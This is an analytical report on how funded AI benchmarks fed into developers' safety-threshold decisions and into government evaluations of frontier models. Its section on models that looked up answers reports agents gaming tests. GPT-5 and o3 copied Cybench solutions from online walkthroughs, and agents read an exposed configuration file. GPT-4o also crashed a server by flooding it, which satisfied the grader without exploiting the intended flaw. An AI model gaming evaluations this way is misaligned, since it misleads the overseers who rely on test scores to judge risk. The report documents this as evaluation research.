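METR's later measure, the time horizon, has had wider influence. METR times skilled people on a large collection of tasks, including those in RE-Bench, and estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time. A model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds on about half the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The measure is easy to understand and has no maximum score, but METR must keep adding longer tasks to measure better models.

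OpenAI's 2025 report on GPT-5 included METR's assessment, which relied heavily on this measure. In its report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that METR's testing was consistent with its own assessment of risk. In both cases METR worked directly with the model, so the influence comes from METR's testing as much as from a published set of tasks.

CORE-Bench, from Arvind Narayanan's group at Princeton, tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of a published paper from its code and data. It has 270 tasks based on 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. Narayanan also leads the project that received Open Philanthropy's grant for an AI research benchmark, but whether that grant funded CORE-Bench is unconfirmed. Open Philanthropy's record does not name CORE-Bench, and the subjects match only in part, since the grant description is mostly about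 AI research and CORE-Bench also covers other fields.

No use of CORE-Bench was found in any leading developer's model report. Its creators declared it solved in December 2025, just over a year after its release. Claude Opus 4.5's score had risen from 42% to 78% when Anthropic's Claude Code replaced the creators' own agent software, and then to 95% after they corrected grading errors.

The evidence of a grant link is stronger for TheAgentCompany, from Carnegie Mellon University. It simulates a small software company, with 175 tasks for engineers, managers, finance staff and others. An agent has to browse internal websites, write code and message simulated colleagues. The best agent completed 24% of the tasks when the benchmark came out in December 2024. Graham Neubig, one of its authors, had received his grant for a benchmark of web-based office work nine months earlier. The people, dates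 and type of work match, but Open Philanthropy's record of the grant does not name the benchmark.

Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5 has seven sections on professional work, which cover newer tests such as GDPval-AA and OfficeQA, but none is devoted to TheAgentCompany. Epoch AI includes TheAgentCompany among the 59 benchmarks in its capabilities index, along with METR's time horizon, FrontierMath, GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench Verified. The index does not list RE-Bench or CORE-Bench, though RE-Bench contributes to it through the time horizon.

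## Safety frameworks and decisions about capability thresholds

The leading developers' safety frameworks mostly describe dangerous abilities in words, rather than naming a benchmark and a score above which a model needs stronger safeguards. Each developer chooses its own tests for each new model, so funded benchmarks could influence decisions mainly through developers' judgements about particular models.

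### What the frameworks say

The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, names no benchmark and ties none of its four thresholds to a test score. A model reaches one of these thresholds if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet say in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

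The numbers in the threshold for automated research concern cost and speed. A model would cross it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost "within a factor of 5". Anthropic would also consider it crossed if AI progress became twice as fast and automation was a plausible cause.

In October 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance. Since then it has had to argue that each model is far enough from the capability thresholds. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, let the company release a model with its ordinary safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, but did not quantify that distance.

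OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of dangerous ability and sets a High and a Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI was rewriting the document in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Cyber thresholds are the easiest to compare, because the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) collected six companies' thresholds as of January 2026. None of these thresholds includes a benchmark or a score. The forum also listed public benchmarks that the companies cited in their model cards and technical reports.

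| Developer | What the cyber threshold describes | Benchmarks cited in its reports |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Helping a moderately skilled person discover valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them | Cybench, CTIBench, CyberMetric, SECURE |
| Anthropic | Significantly enhancing or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks | Cybench, CyberGym, SWE-bench Verified |
| Google DeepMind | Enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional harm on a severe scale | SWE-bench Verified |
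| Meta | Outcomes such as an automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network | Cybench, CyberSecEval 4 |
| Microsoft | Four levels, from gathering public information to helping a low-skilled person exploit major flaws | SecBench |
| OpenAI | High: automating attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. Critical: finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help | CVE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified |

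The list of benchmarks is incomplete, but it shows that Amazon and Meta also used Cybench. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that its policy set no formal threshold for the cyber abilities in the table, and none of the four thresholds in its 2026 policy is about cyberattacks.

The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to base cyber decisions on several tests and other evidence, since one test is unlikely to be conclusive. It acknowledges that nobody yet knows which combination of evidence is enough. Developers also have to judge for themselves how much help counts as "significant".

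Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds, which give early warning before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks but did not reach the dangerous level, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compared eight developers' safety tests.

xAI, which had mentioned four biology tests in a 2025 draft policy, later ran several benchmarks on its Grok 4 model, including Cybench, WMDP and the text questions of the Virology Capabilities Test. Its use of the virology test therefore went beyond a mention. However, the Future of Life Institute listed no classification of Grok 4 under a safety framework, so the scores did not support a published decision about a threshold.

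The institute listed no named biology or cyber tests for three Chinese models: DeepSeek's R1, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Without published tests, outsiders cannot tell whether the developers checked these models against any capability threshold.

### Why low scores are more informative than high ones

Anthropic distinguishes between rule-out and rule-in tests. If a model does badly enough on a rule-out test, Anthropic can be confident that the model is below a threshold. A rule-in test has to show that a model has crossed the threshold, which is much harder and usually involves a study of human uplift, or how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. Most of Anthropic's tests for the Claude 4 models were rule-out tests.

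Benchmarks are more useful for ruling out a dangerous capability than for confirming one, because they typically test one skill that a larger task requires. A model that cannot help fix failed virus experiments is unlikely to get a beginner all the way through making a dangerous virus. Even if the model can help, the beginner may still fail at another step, such as obtaining materials.

One of Anthropic's software tests for Claude 4 used the 42 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that would take a software engineer more than an hour. The cut-off was a pass rate above 50%, averaged over ten runs. Claude Opus 4 solved an average of 16.6 tasks, or about 40%, which Anthropic counted as evidence that the model was below the checkpoint for doing engineering work alone.

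In another test, the model had to write a program that removes near-duplicate lines from a file. Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 trials and Claude Sonnet 4 in 8 of 29, so both passed the cut-off of 20%. Anthropic declared the test saturated and no longer valid for ruling anything out, but did not conclude that either model could do a wide range of engineering work.

Low scores are reassuring only if the testers got the model to perform as well as it could. In a 2024 review of its own practice, Anthropic (2026) found that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. It thought the risk of having substantially underestimated its models was low.

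A similar doubt arose about Claude 4's scores. On a set of AI research tasks with a cut-off of 0.6, Opus 4 scored 0.355 and Sonnet 4 scored 0.365, while the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.440. Anthropic suspected that this was partly because it had tuned the instructions for the older model. All three models scored far below the cut-off, so a modest underestimate would not have changed the conclusion, though it could have for a model closer to the cut-off.

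### Anthropic's ASL-3 decision

The best-documented threshold decision is Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards against theft and misuse. The safeguards include stronger security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and filters that block help with biological weapons.

Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 for a model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When it announced the decision, Anthropic explained that the policy also required ASL-3 if the company had not yet established that a model was far enough below that threshold. Opus 4 could therefore require ASL-3 without proof that it was dangerous.

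Claude Sonnet 3.7, released earlier in 2025, was far enough below the threshold not to need the stronger protections, but it had improved on tasks related to biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after that launch to give its next most advanced model those protections even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. Anthropic wanted to have the safeguards ready early and to gain experience with them.

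Anthropic ran seven kinds of biology test to check the two Claude 4 models against the ASL-3 threshold. Two of these tests used grant-funded benchmarks, the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench.

| Test | Anthropic's cut-off | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human uplift trial | 2.8 times or less: acceptable risk. 5 times or more: significant additional risk | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
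| Conversations with biosecurity experts | None | Substantially more risk in some areas | Some improvement, too little to increase harm |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50%: ruled out. Above 80%: ruled in | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | Same as task 1 | 72% | 63.5% |
| Virology Capabilities Test (funded) | 22.1%, the expert average | Above | Above |
| Questions about biological weapons | Expert level on at least 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
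| Evading the checks of DNA suppliers | A workable design for at least one pathogen that evades several checks | Not reached | Not reached |
| Four parts of LAB-Bench (funded) | Human level on all four | Reached on three | Close to human level |

In the uplift trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25% and the Opus 4 group 63%, which gives the uplift of 2.53. Every participant made at least one critical error.

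Opus 4's result was below Anthropic's cut-off of 2.8, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out the risk. This was reasonable for such a small trial. The Opus 4 group averaged 63%, with a margin of 13 points either way, and an average of 70% would have reached the cut-off.

The long virology tasks produced the clearest warning. They tested whether a model working as an agent could complete several steps towards obtaining a virus, including the design work and the laboratory instructions. Opus 4 scored above the rule-in cut-off on one task and in the middle zone, where Anthropic's rules called for more evidence, on the other. Sonnet 4 scored in the middle zone on both.

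The two funded benchmarks had less influence on Anthropic's decision to apply ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4. The model passed the cut-off for concern on the Virology Capabilities Test, but so did Sonnet 4 and the older Sonnet 3.7, and Anthropic released both with its ordinary ASL-2 safeguards. Opus 4 missed the cut-off on LAB-Bench because it was well below human level at interpreting figures, but Anthropic applied ASL-3 anyway.

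In explaining the decision, Anthropic emphasised the virus acquisition tasks, the experts' sessions and the model's better use of tools. Some outside testers had also told the company that Opus 4 behaved in a qualitatively different way from any model they had tested before. Both funded benchmarks were part of the assessment, and Anthropic's summary mentioned progress on knowledge-based tests, so both benchmarks reach the third level of adoption, citation in a threshold decision. But Anthropic would probably have made the same decision without either benchmark.

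The decision was also provisional. Anthropic was still studying whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 and said it might return to the ordinary safeguards if the model did not.

#### Ruling out the next level

Anthropic also had to show that Opus 4 did not need the even stricter ASL-4 safeguards, which are meant for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes. It relied on three kinds of evidence. Opus 4 averaged 0.45 on a set of creative biology questions, close to Sonnet 3.7's 0.41. On four of six computational biology tasks, all the models scored clearly below the rule-out threshold. An expert who talked with Opus 4 for two days thought it unlikely to help other experts to a seriously worrying degree.

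Anthropic acknowledged that some of this evidence was weak. The creative biology questions had no clear pass mark and did not yet have a human baseline, so the company did not treat them as a strong reason to rule out ASL-4. On some of the computational tasks, models could get high scores by finding or remembering published answers.

*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* objected that Anthropic had not publicly defined ASL-4, although its 2023 policy had promised a definition by the time the company reached ASL-3. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. By then, the policy described the abilities that would require more than ASL-3, but outsiders could not tell from the creative biology scores how close Opus 4 was to those abilities.

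### OpenAI's High and Critical ratings

OpenAI gave its first High rating in biology to ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, a month after warning that future models might reach that level, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). It then treated GPT-5 as High too. For GPT-5, the Future of Life Institute lists:

- long questions about five stages of creating a biological threat
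- the version of the Virology Capabilities Test with images
- the ProtocolQA part of LAB-Bench, with written answers
- unpublished questions about tacit knowledge from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific
- TroubleshootingBench, a test based on real laboratory errors
- an outside assessment by SecureBio.

Two of these six use funded benchmarks, and SecureBio's assessment also included virology questions. As with Opus 4, they were part of a much larger body of evidence. It is unclear how much weight OpenAI gave each test, so the list is evidence that the benchmarks were used in a threshold assessment, but not that they were decisive.

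The role of a funded benchmark is easier to see in cybersecurity. Scores on OpenAI's competition-style hacking tasks rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. Axios reported that by December the company was planning as though each new model could reach a High rating. Like Anthropic, OpenAI was preparing for a rating before its tests required one.

The strongest case of a funded benchmark influencing a threshold decision is OpenAI's decision in February 2026 to apply the High safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex. CVE-Bench was one of the three main tests OpenAI used. A clear failure on it would have given OpenAI a reason to keep the lower rating, as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's inconsistent results did three months earlier.

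OpenAI went further with GPT-6 Astra later in 2026. In August, it announced that, based on test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity. It had rated all its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, High or lower. By September 1, it had determined that Astra posed a Critical risk, the first model to do so, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

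The company had therefore moved from being unable to rule out the level to concluding that Astra had reached it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) attributes the rating to Astra's ability, with the right tools and access, to find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. CVE-Bench could not have shown this, because it tests known flaws in free web applications. GPT-5.3-Codex had also nearly saturated the benchmark, which left little room to distinguish a High model from a Critical one.

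The rating affected who could use the model's most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI released Astra widely on September 3 with stronger protections. But it planned to let a group of testers use the model for advanced cybersecurity work first, and then extend that access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

### How well the asymmetry fits the cases

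The decisions mostly fit the idea that low scores can rule out a danger, but high scores need other evidence to confirm one. When Sonnet 4 passed the virology test, Anthropic considered evidence from the uplift trial and the experts before concluding that the model was below the threshold. When GPT-5.3-Codex passed its three tests, OpenAI did not claim to have proved that the model reached the High threshold.

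Opus 4 is a partial exception. Its uplift and LAB-Bench results were both below Anthropic's cut-offs, but neither was enough to rule out the risk. In practice, a score has to be well below the cut-off to do that, especially when the test is small or other results are worrying.

Developers can also disagree about what counts as a low score. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind assessed Gemini 2.5 Pro using the virology test, three parts of LAB-Bench, WMDP and open-ended questions from experts, and concluded that the model was below even its alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's cut-off on the virology test was the expert average, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored well above that in SecureBio's own testing.

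The comparison is inexact because Google DeepMind used a version of the virology test in which the model picks a single answer. Still, one company lost confidence in the test over a score that was compatible with a "below" rating at another. Developers need to agree on a cut-off as well as a benchmark to have a common standard.

When a model scores high on benchmarks, developers need other evidence to judge its risk, and that evidence is slow to collect. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) described biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of its quick tests, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

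The same thing happened with the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but wrote that ruling this out had become harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Anthropic now publishes a separate sabotage risk report for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

A benchmark is most useful to a threshold decision while leading models still fail it. The virology test was too late for Opus 4 because Anthropic's previous model had already passed the cut-off. If a funder's grant takes two years to produce a benchmark, the test needs to be well beyond the abilities of current models, or it may come out after its most useful period.

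### Who chooses the tests and cut-offs

Critics object that the developer chooses the tests, sets the cut-offs and interprets the results. Ho and Berg argued that companies have an incentive to test too little or under-report dangerous abilities, because a strict finding can delay a launch or add costs. They trusted tests by outside organisations, such as UK AISI, CAISI and SecureBio, more.

They also found Anthropic's uplift cut-offs hard to interpret. The company did not explain where 2.8 and 5 came from, and it did not publish the grading rules or the range of possible scores. Five times the control group's 25% is 125%, which would be impossible if 100% was the maximum. Anthropic also gave an alternative cut-off, a raw uplift of 0.8, but did not explain it.

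The written thresholds also leave room for interpretation. Stelling and colleagues found that they often depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. OpenAI's High cyber threshold is vague, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, which also raises concerns about the threshold's focus on automation, since a model could make human hackers far more effective before it automated their work.

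Even a precise threshold would matter less if crossing it did not commit the developer to anything. The first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Since February 2026, the policy has separated Anthropic's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot promise to follow alone. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi called flexibility the new version's basic design principle and argued that the change broke promises people had relied on.

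Developers have practical reasons for not writing scores into their frameworks. Anthropic argues that tests chosen in advance may miss new risks, or may trigger safeguards long before a model is dangerous. Its most accurate tests also change so often that asking its board to approve each one would be impractical. The company had already run into this problem in 2024, when it replaced the placeholder tasks named in its policy with tests it considered better and then had to explain whether it should have amended the policy first.

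The history of the funded benchmarks supports this argument. If a 2024 framework had tied a threshold to Cybench, the rule would have been out of date by early 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 solved every Cybench task Anthropic gave it. A rule based on the expert average in the virology test would have required ASL-3 for Sonnet 3.7, even though Anthropic considered that model far enough below the threshold not to need it.

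This is an argument against fixing a test for years, but a developer could still publish its tests and cut-offs shortly before it assesses each model. It could then replace outdated benchmarks, and outsiders could check that the results had not influenced the cut-offs. Some details of biological weapons tests would have to stay secret, but the pass mark for a public benchmark such as LAB-Bench would not.

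In the ASL-3 decision, Anthropic used its discretion to be more cautious than its own cut-offs required, which is some evidence against the view that developers always interpret results in their own favour. However, Anthropic later wrote that it had introduced ASL-3 at a reasonable cost but might not be able to do the same for higher levels. The incentive to read an ambiguous result as reassuring will be stronger when the safeguards are expensive enough to delay a major release.

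## Government tests of frontier models

Government testers have no product to launch, so their choice of benchmarks is a useful check on the developers' choices. In late 2024, the US institute, now CAISI, used two grant-funded benchmarks, LAB-Bench and Cybench, when it tested American models before release. By the summer of 2026, CAISI's published reports on new models no longer gave scores on any benchmark known to be grant-funded, though its charts of progress still used some older results.

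### The joint tests of 2024

In November 2024, US AISI and UK AISI published the results of a joint test of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Before Anthropic released the model in October, they tested it for a limited period and shared their first findings with the company. Each institute ran its own tests, which covered biology, cybersecurity, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards.

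The US institute used a public benchmark in each area: LAB-Bench for biology, Cybench for cybersecurity, MLAgentBench for machine-learning engineering and HarmBench for safeguards. UK AISI relied largely on its own tasks and did not publish its biology findings. Open Philanthropy later credited both institutes with using LAB-Bench and Cybench, but in the published results, only the US institute used them.

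The US institute said it chose LAB-Bench because it covers practical research tasks and has a human baseline from PhD-level experts. Most public benchmarks instead test textbook knowledge. Models already matched experts on many of those tests, so a slightly higher score on one would have revealed little about risk. Open Philanthropy had asked for tasks that resemble real work, which seems to have contributed to the institute's choice of LAB-Bench.

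The institute ran five of the eight public question sets, 1,166 questions in all, and tried to make the comparison with human experts fair. The experts had used software for the questions on DNA sequences and cloning, so the institute gave the models a Python programming tool with biology packages. The experts could also skip questions, while the models had to answer them all, so the institute credited each skipped question with the success rate of a random guess. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better than the experts on sequences, about as well on tables, and clearly worse on cloning, laboratory protocols and figures.

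The US institute fixed bugs in some Cybench tasks, moved the benchmark to UK AISI's Inspect software and gave each model ten attempts per task. The new Claude solved 32.5% of the tasks, and its score differed from the best older model's by less than the measurement error. Raising the limit from 50 to 100 messages per attempt added less than one percentage point, so the limit was not the main reason the model failed tasks.

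UK AISI used 47 hacking challenges, 15 from a public competition and 32 private. The public challenges came with data on how human competitors had done. The private ones could represent particular kinds of misuse and were less likely to be in a model's training text. Models scored slightly lower on the private challenges, possibly because they had seen some of the public ones, but there were too few challenges to tell.

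When the model failed, British staff also stepped in to find out how much help it needed. In one challenge, it could not write a working attack even after they gave it the right strategy and part of the code. In another, it found two of the three weaknesses but could not exploit the one at the core of the task. Both attempts get a zero under pass-or-fail scoring.

A month later, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a similar test of OpenAI's o1 that did not cover safeguards. The table shows the main comparable results.

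| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best other model, November | o1 | Best other model, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, solved within ten attempts (funded) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK hacking tasks at "technical non-expert" level, solved within ten attempts | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| MLAgentBench, where 100% is the best human result | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK software tasks | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |

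On Cybench, o1 solved every task that any other model had solved and three more, all in cryptography. On the UK tasks it was no better than Claude. The early version of o1 had trouble using tools, which the testers only partly fixed, so its scores may be too low.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also one of the comparison models in December, so its MLAgentBench average must have fallen from 57% to 49% or less within a month, although the model was the same. The US institute ran both tests, but it had changed the number of attempts and the limits on each one. The benchmark also had only nine tasks.

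In the o1 test, the US institute also checked whether models could guess LAB-Bench answers by ruling out unlikely options, as FutureHouse had suspected. It rewrote 200 of the sequence questions so that models had to supply an answer. Most models, including o1, then scored lower. Many of o1's wrong answers were off by one, such as 380 instead of 379, so some of the drop reflects strict marking.

Specialists from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency (NSA) also reviewed records of the models' attempts at Cybench tasks and gave opinions on how realistic the tasks were, which is a deeper use than running a test and publishing the score. Both institutes warned that their results should not be taken as a sign that either model was safe or fit for release. The two benchmarks reached the highest level of adoption, but neither report describes a change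 to a launch.

### CAISI's reports on Chinese models

The next published tests followed President Trump's AI Action Plan, which directed CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China. In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Some of the benchmarks were public, and CAISI built others privately with universities and other federal agencies.

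The best American model scored highest on almost every benchmark, and its leads were largest in software and cybersecurity. On Cybench, DeepSeek V3.1 scored 40% and GPT-5 scored 74%, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick called the report clear evidence that "American AI dominates".

Open Philanthropy funded Cybench to help people notice when models became dangerous, but here it served partly to show a national lead. That doesn't make the scores less accurate, but the models were already public, so the test could not affect whether they were released.

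In December 2025, CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking on the same two cyber benchmarks, Cybench and CVE-Bench, and published the scores beside those of the earlier models.

| Model | Cybench | CVE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 73.5% | 65.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 46.9% | 66.7% |
| gpt-oss | 49.5% | 42.2% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 40.0% | 50.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 40.0% | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 35.5% | 36.0% |
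| DeepSeek R1 | 16.7% | 26.7% |

Cybench and CVE-Bench often rank models differently. Kimi K2 Thinking tied with DeepSeek V3.1 on Cybench but led it by 14 points on CVE-Bench. Claude Opus 4 was slightly behind the open-weight gpt-oss on one benchmark and far ahead on the other. A tester using only one benchmark would have missed these differences, so there was some value in funding overlapping cyber projects.

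CAISI ran its own version of CVE-Bench, which combined some of the public tasks with private ones. CAISI's predecessor had helped develop the benchmark, so this use is weaker evidence of adoption.

### Models that looked up the answers

In late 2025, CAISI built an AI tool to search the records of its past tests for cheating, and people checked every successful case it found. CAISI found that GPT-5 had used answers from the internet to solve Cybench tasks in three cases, and o3 had done so in one. Competitors often publish walkthroughs after a hacking contest ends. In one attempt, GPT-5 downloaded a walkthrough, searched it for the characters that begin a flag, and submitted what it found.

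Agents also found a Cybench solution much closer to hand, in a configuration file that was accessible from the test environment by mistake.

Cybench uses tasks from recent competitions, which helps keep the answers out of training text. But a model that can search the web during the test could still find any solutions posted by then.

The effect on the published scores was probably small. If GPT-5 had made only one attempt at each of the 40 tasks, three copied answers would have added 7.5 percentage points, and with more attempts they would have added less. GPT-5 led DeepSeek V3.1 by more than 30 points. But CAISI found no successful copying by the DeepSeek and Alibaba models it checked, or by older American ones. More capable agents are better at finding answers, so copying inflates the scores of the models that testers most want to measure.

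A high score on a public benchmark is therefore weak evidence of capability until someone has read through the model's attempts. A low score is still informative, and may be more so, because a model that fails even when it can look up the answers is unlikely to be a capable attacker. Cutting off internet access would stop models from searching for answers, but some tests require that access. CAISI left it on for SWE-bench Verified so that agents could install software, and o3 used it to look up how the developers had fixed the bug.

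In CVE-Bench, agents could satisfy the scoring program without exploiting the intended flaw. In one task, GPT-4o was supposed to send a specially designed request that would trap the server in an endless loop. Instead, it flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding, which takes far less skill.

CAISI's private tasks did not protect it from such loopholes, and it planned to adopt the fixes the benchmark's developers had made to the public version. Public benchmarks have the advantage that many people use them, so somebody is likely to notice when a task is broken.

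### CAISI builds its own suite

By May 2026, CAISI was mostly measuring hacking and programming with tests it had assembled itself. The table in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) listed nine benchmarks, which did not include Cybench or CVE-Bench. The only cyber benchmark was CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI built from 285 difficult hacking challenges on a platform run by Arizona State University. For software, CAISI kept SWE-bench Verified and added PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language.

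CAISI did not explain why it dropped the older cyber benchmarks from the table, but the most likely reason is saturation. Claude Opus 4.6 had solved every Cybench task that Anthropic gave it. It scored only 46% on the new benchmark, CTF-Archive-Diamond, while GPT-5.5 scored 71%, so that benchmark could still distinguish between the two models.

To combine the results, CAISI used item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. It gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The model's chance of success is then σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty, and it approaches 100% as ability rises further above difficulty. CAISI gives the five subject areas equal weight and converts the abilities to a scale on which a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5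 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of success on the same task would be about 14 times as high.

On this scale, DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of about two months. The estimates differed largely because of tests DeepSeek had not reported, including PortBench, on which DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60%. On GPQA Diamond, which anyone can run, the two models were one point apart.

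Nobody outside CAISI can reproduce a PortBench score, so a reader who suspects an American agency of favouring American models has no way to check. CAISI says it committed to its overall suite beforehand and did not pick benchmarks by their results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA Diamond score to make sure that it was running the model properly.

Choosing the suite in advance is a good answer to the charge of cherry-picking, but it does not reveal broken tasks or loopholes like those in CVE-Bench. The suite may still have favoured certain skills from the start, and outsiders cannot verify the commitment unless CAISI publishes its list before testing. By July 2026 CAISI was describing CTF-Archive as a public benchmark, which allows others to check it but also makes it easier for solutions to spread.

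CAISI's private benchmarks reduce the demand for grant-funded ones, but they can still bring work to outside builders. Universities helped CAISI build some of its private tests, and SecureBio took on government work in 2025. Building a private benchmark for a government leaves even less of a public record than a grant does.

### Old benchmarks in the trend charts

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) listed the funded benchmarks Cybench, CVE-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam as "historical", but CAISI still used models' earlier scores on them to chart progress over time. Item response theory can place models on one scale even when they took different tests, if enough models took more than one. The old scores were useful for placing older models, although the tests had become too easy for the newest ones.

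Humanity's Last Exam therefore also reached the highest level of adoption. CAISI appears to have used the exam in its September 2025 DeepSeek report, since it refers readers to that report for details of all three benchmarks. Three months later, CAISI left the exam out of its table for Kimi K2 Thinking.

For new models, CAISI used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for up to 16 milestones, from reproducing a crash to running its own code. Open Philanthropy asked for this kind of gradual scoring in 2023, but it is unclear who paid for the benchmark.

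GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview. Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, had published no cyber scores to compare with CAISI's.

Two weeks later, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the way the model was hosted limited which tests they could run, and that their estimate of its overall cyber ability came from ExploitBench alone. They published their results a week after the model's release. A public benchmark that already runs on the testers' own software has a clear advantage when time is this short.

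Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and never managed to run its own code, whereas the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that the top American models averaged 76.2%, but the testers did not name them. Outsiders can run ExploitBench themselves, but they cannot check that average without knowing which models it includes. GLM-5.2's score had risen to 24% since the earlier report, another small sign of how much results depend on test conditions.

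The table shows which funded benchmarks appear in the published government tests.

| Published | Model tested | Funded benchmarks | Other main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | LAB-Bench, Cybench | MLAgentBench, HarmBench, UK AISI's own tasks |
| December 2024 | o1 | LAB-Bench, Cybench | MLAgentBench, UK AISI's own tasks |
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Cybench, CVE-Bench, Humanity's Last Exam | SWE-bench Verified, private CAISI tests |
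| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Cybench, CVE-Bench | SWE-bench Verified, GPQA |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | None in the results table | CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Older scores only, in trend charts | ExploitBench, CTF-Archive, PortBench |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | None in the new tests | ExploitBench, a simulated company network |

Cybench stayed in use longest, with about thirteen months between its first and last appearances as a current test. LAB-Bench last appeared in the o1 test, and the reports on Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 include no other benchmark of laboratory biology. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a private set of sensitive biology questions, but measured whether the model would answer and in how much detail, not whether the answers were right. No use of the Virology Capabilities Test was found in these reports. Governments may well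 run it in private, since UK AISI tested both 2024 models for biology and published nothing.

### Simulated company networks

UK AISI uses cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must work through, to test whether it can carry out an attack from start to finish. Hacking challenges with one target and one flag cannot show this. The range in the Kimi K3 test, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

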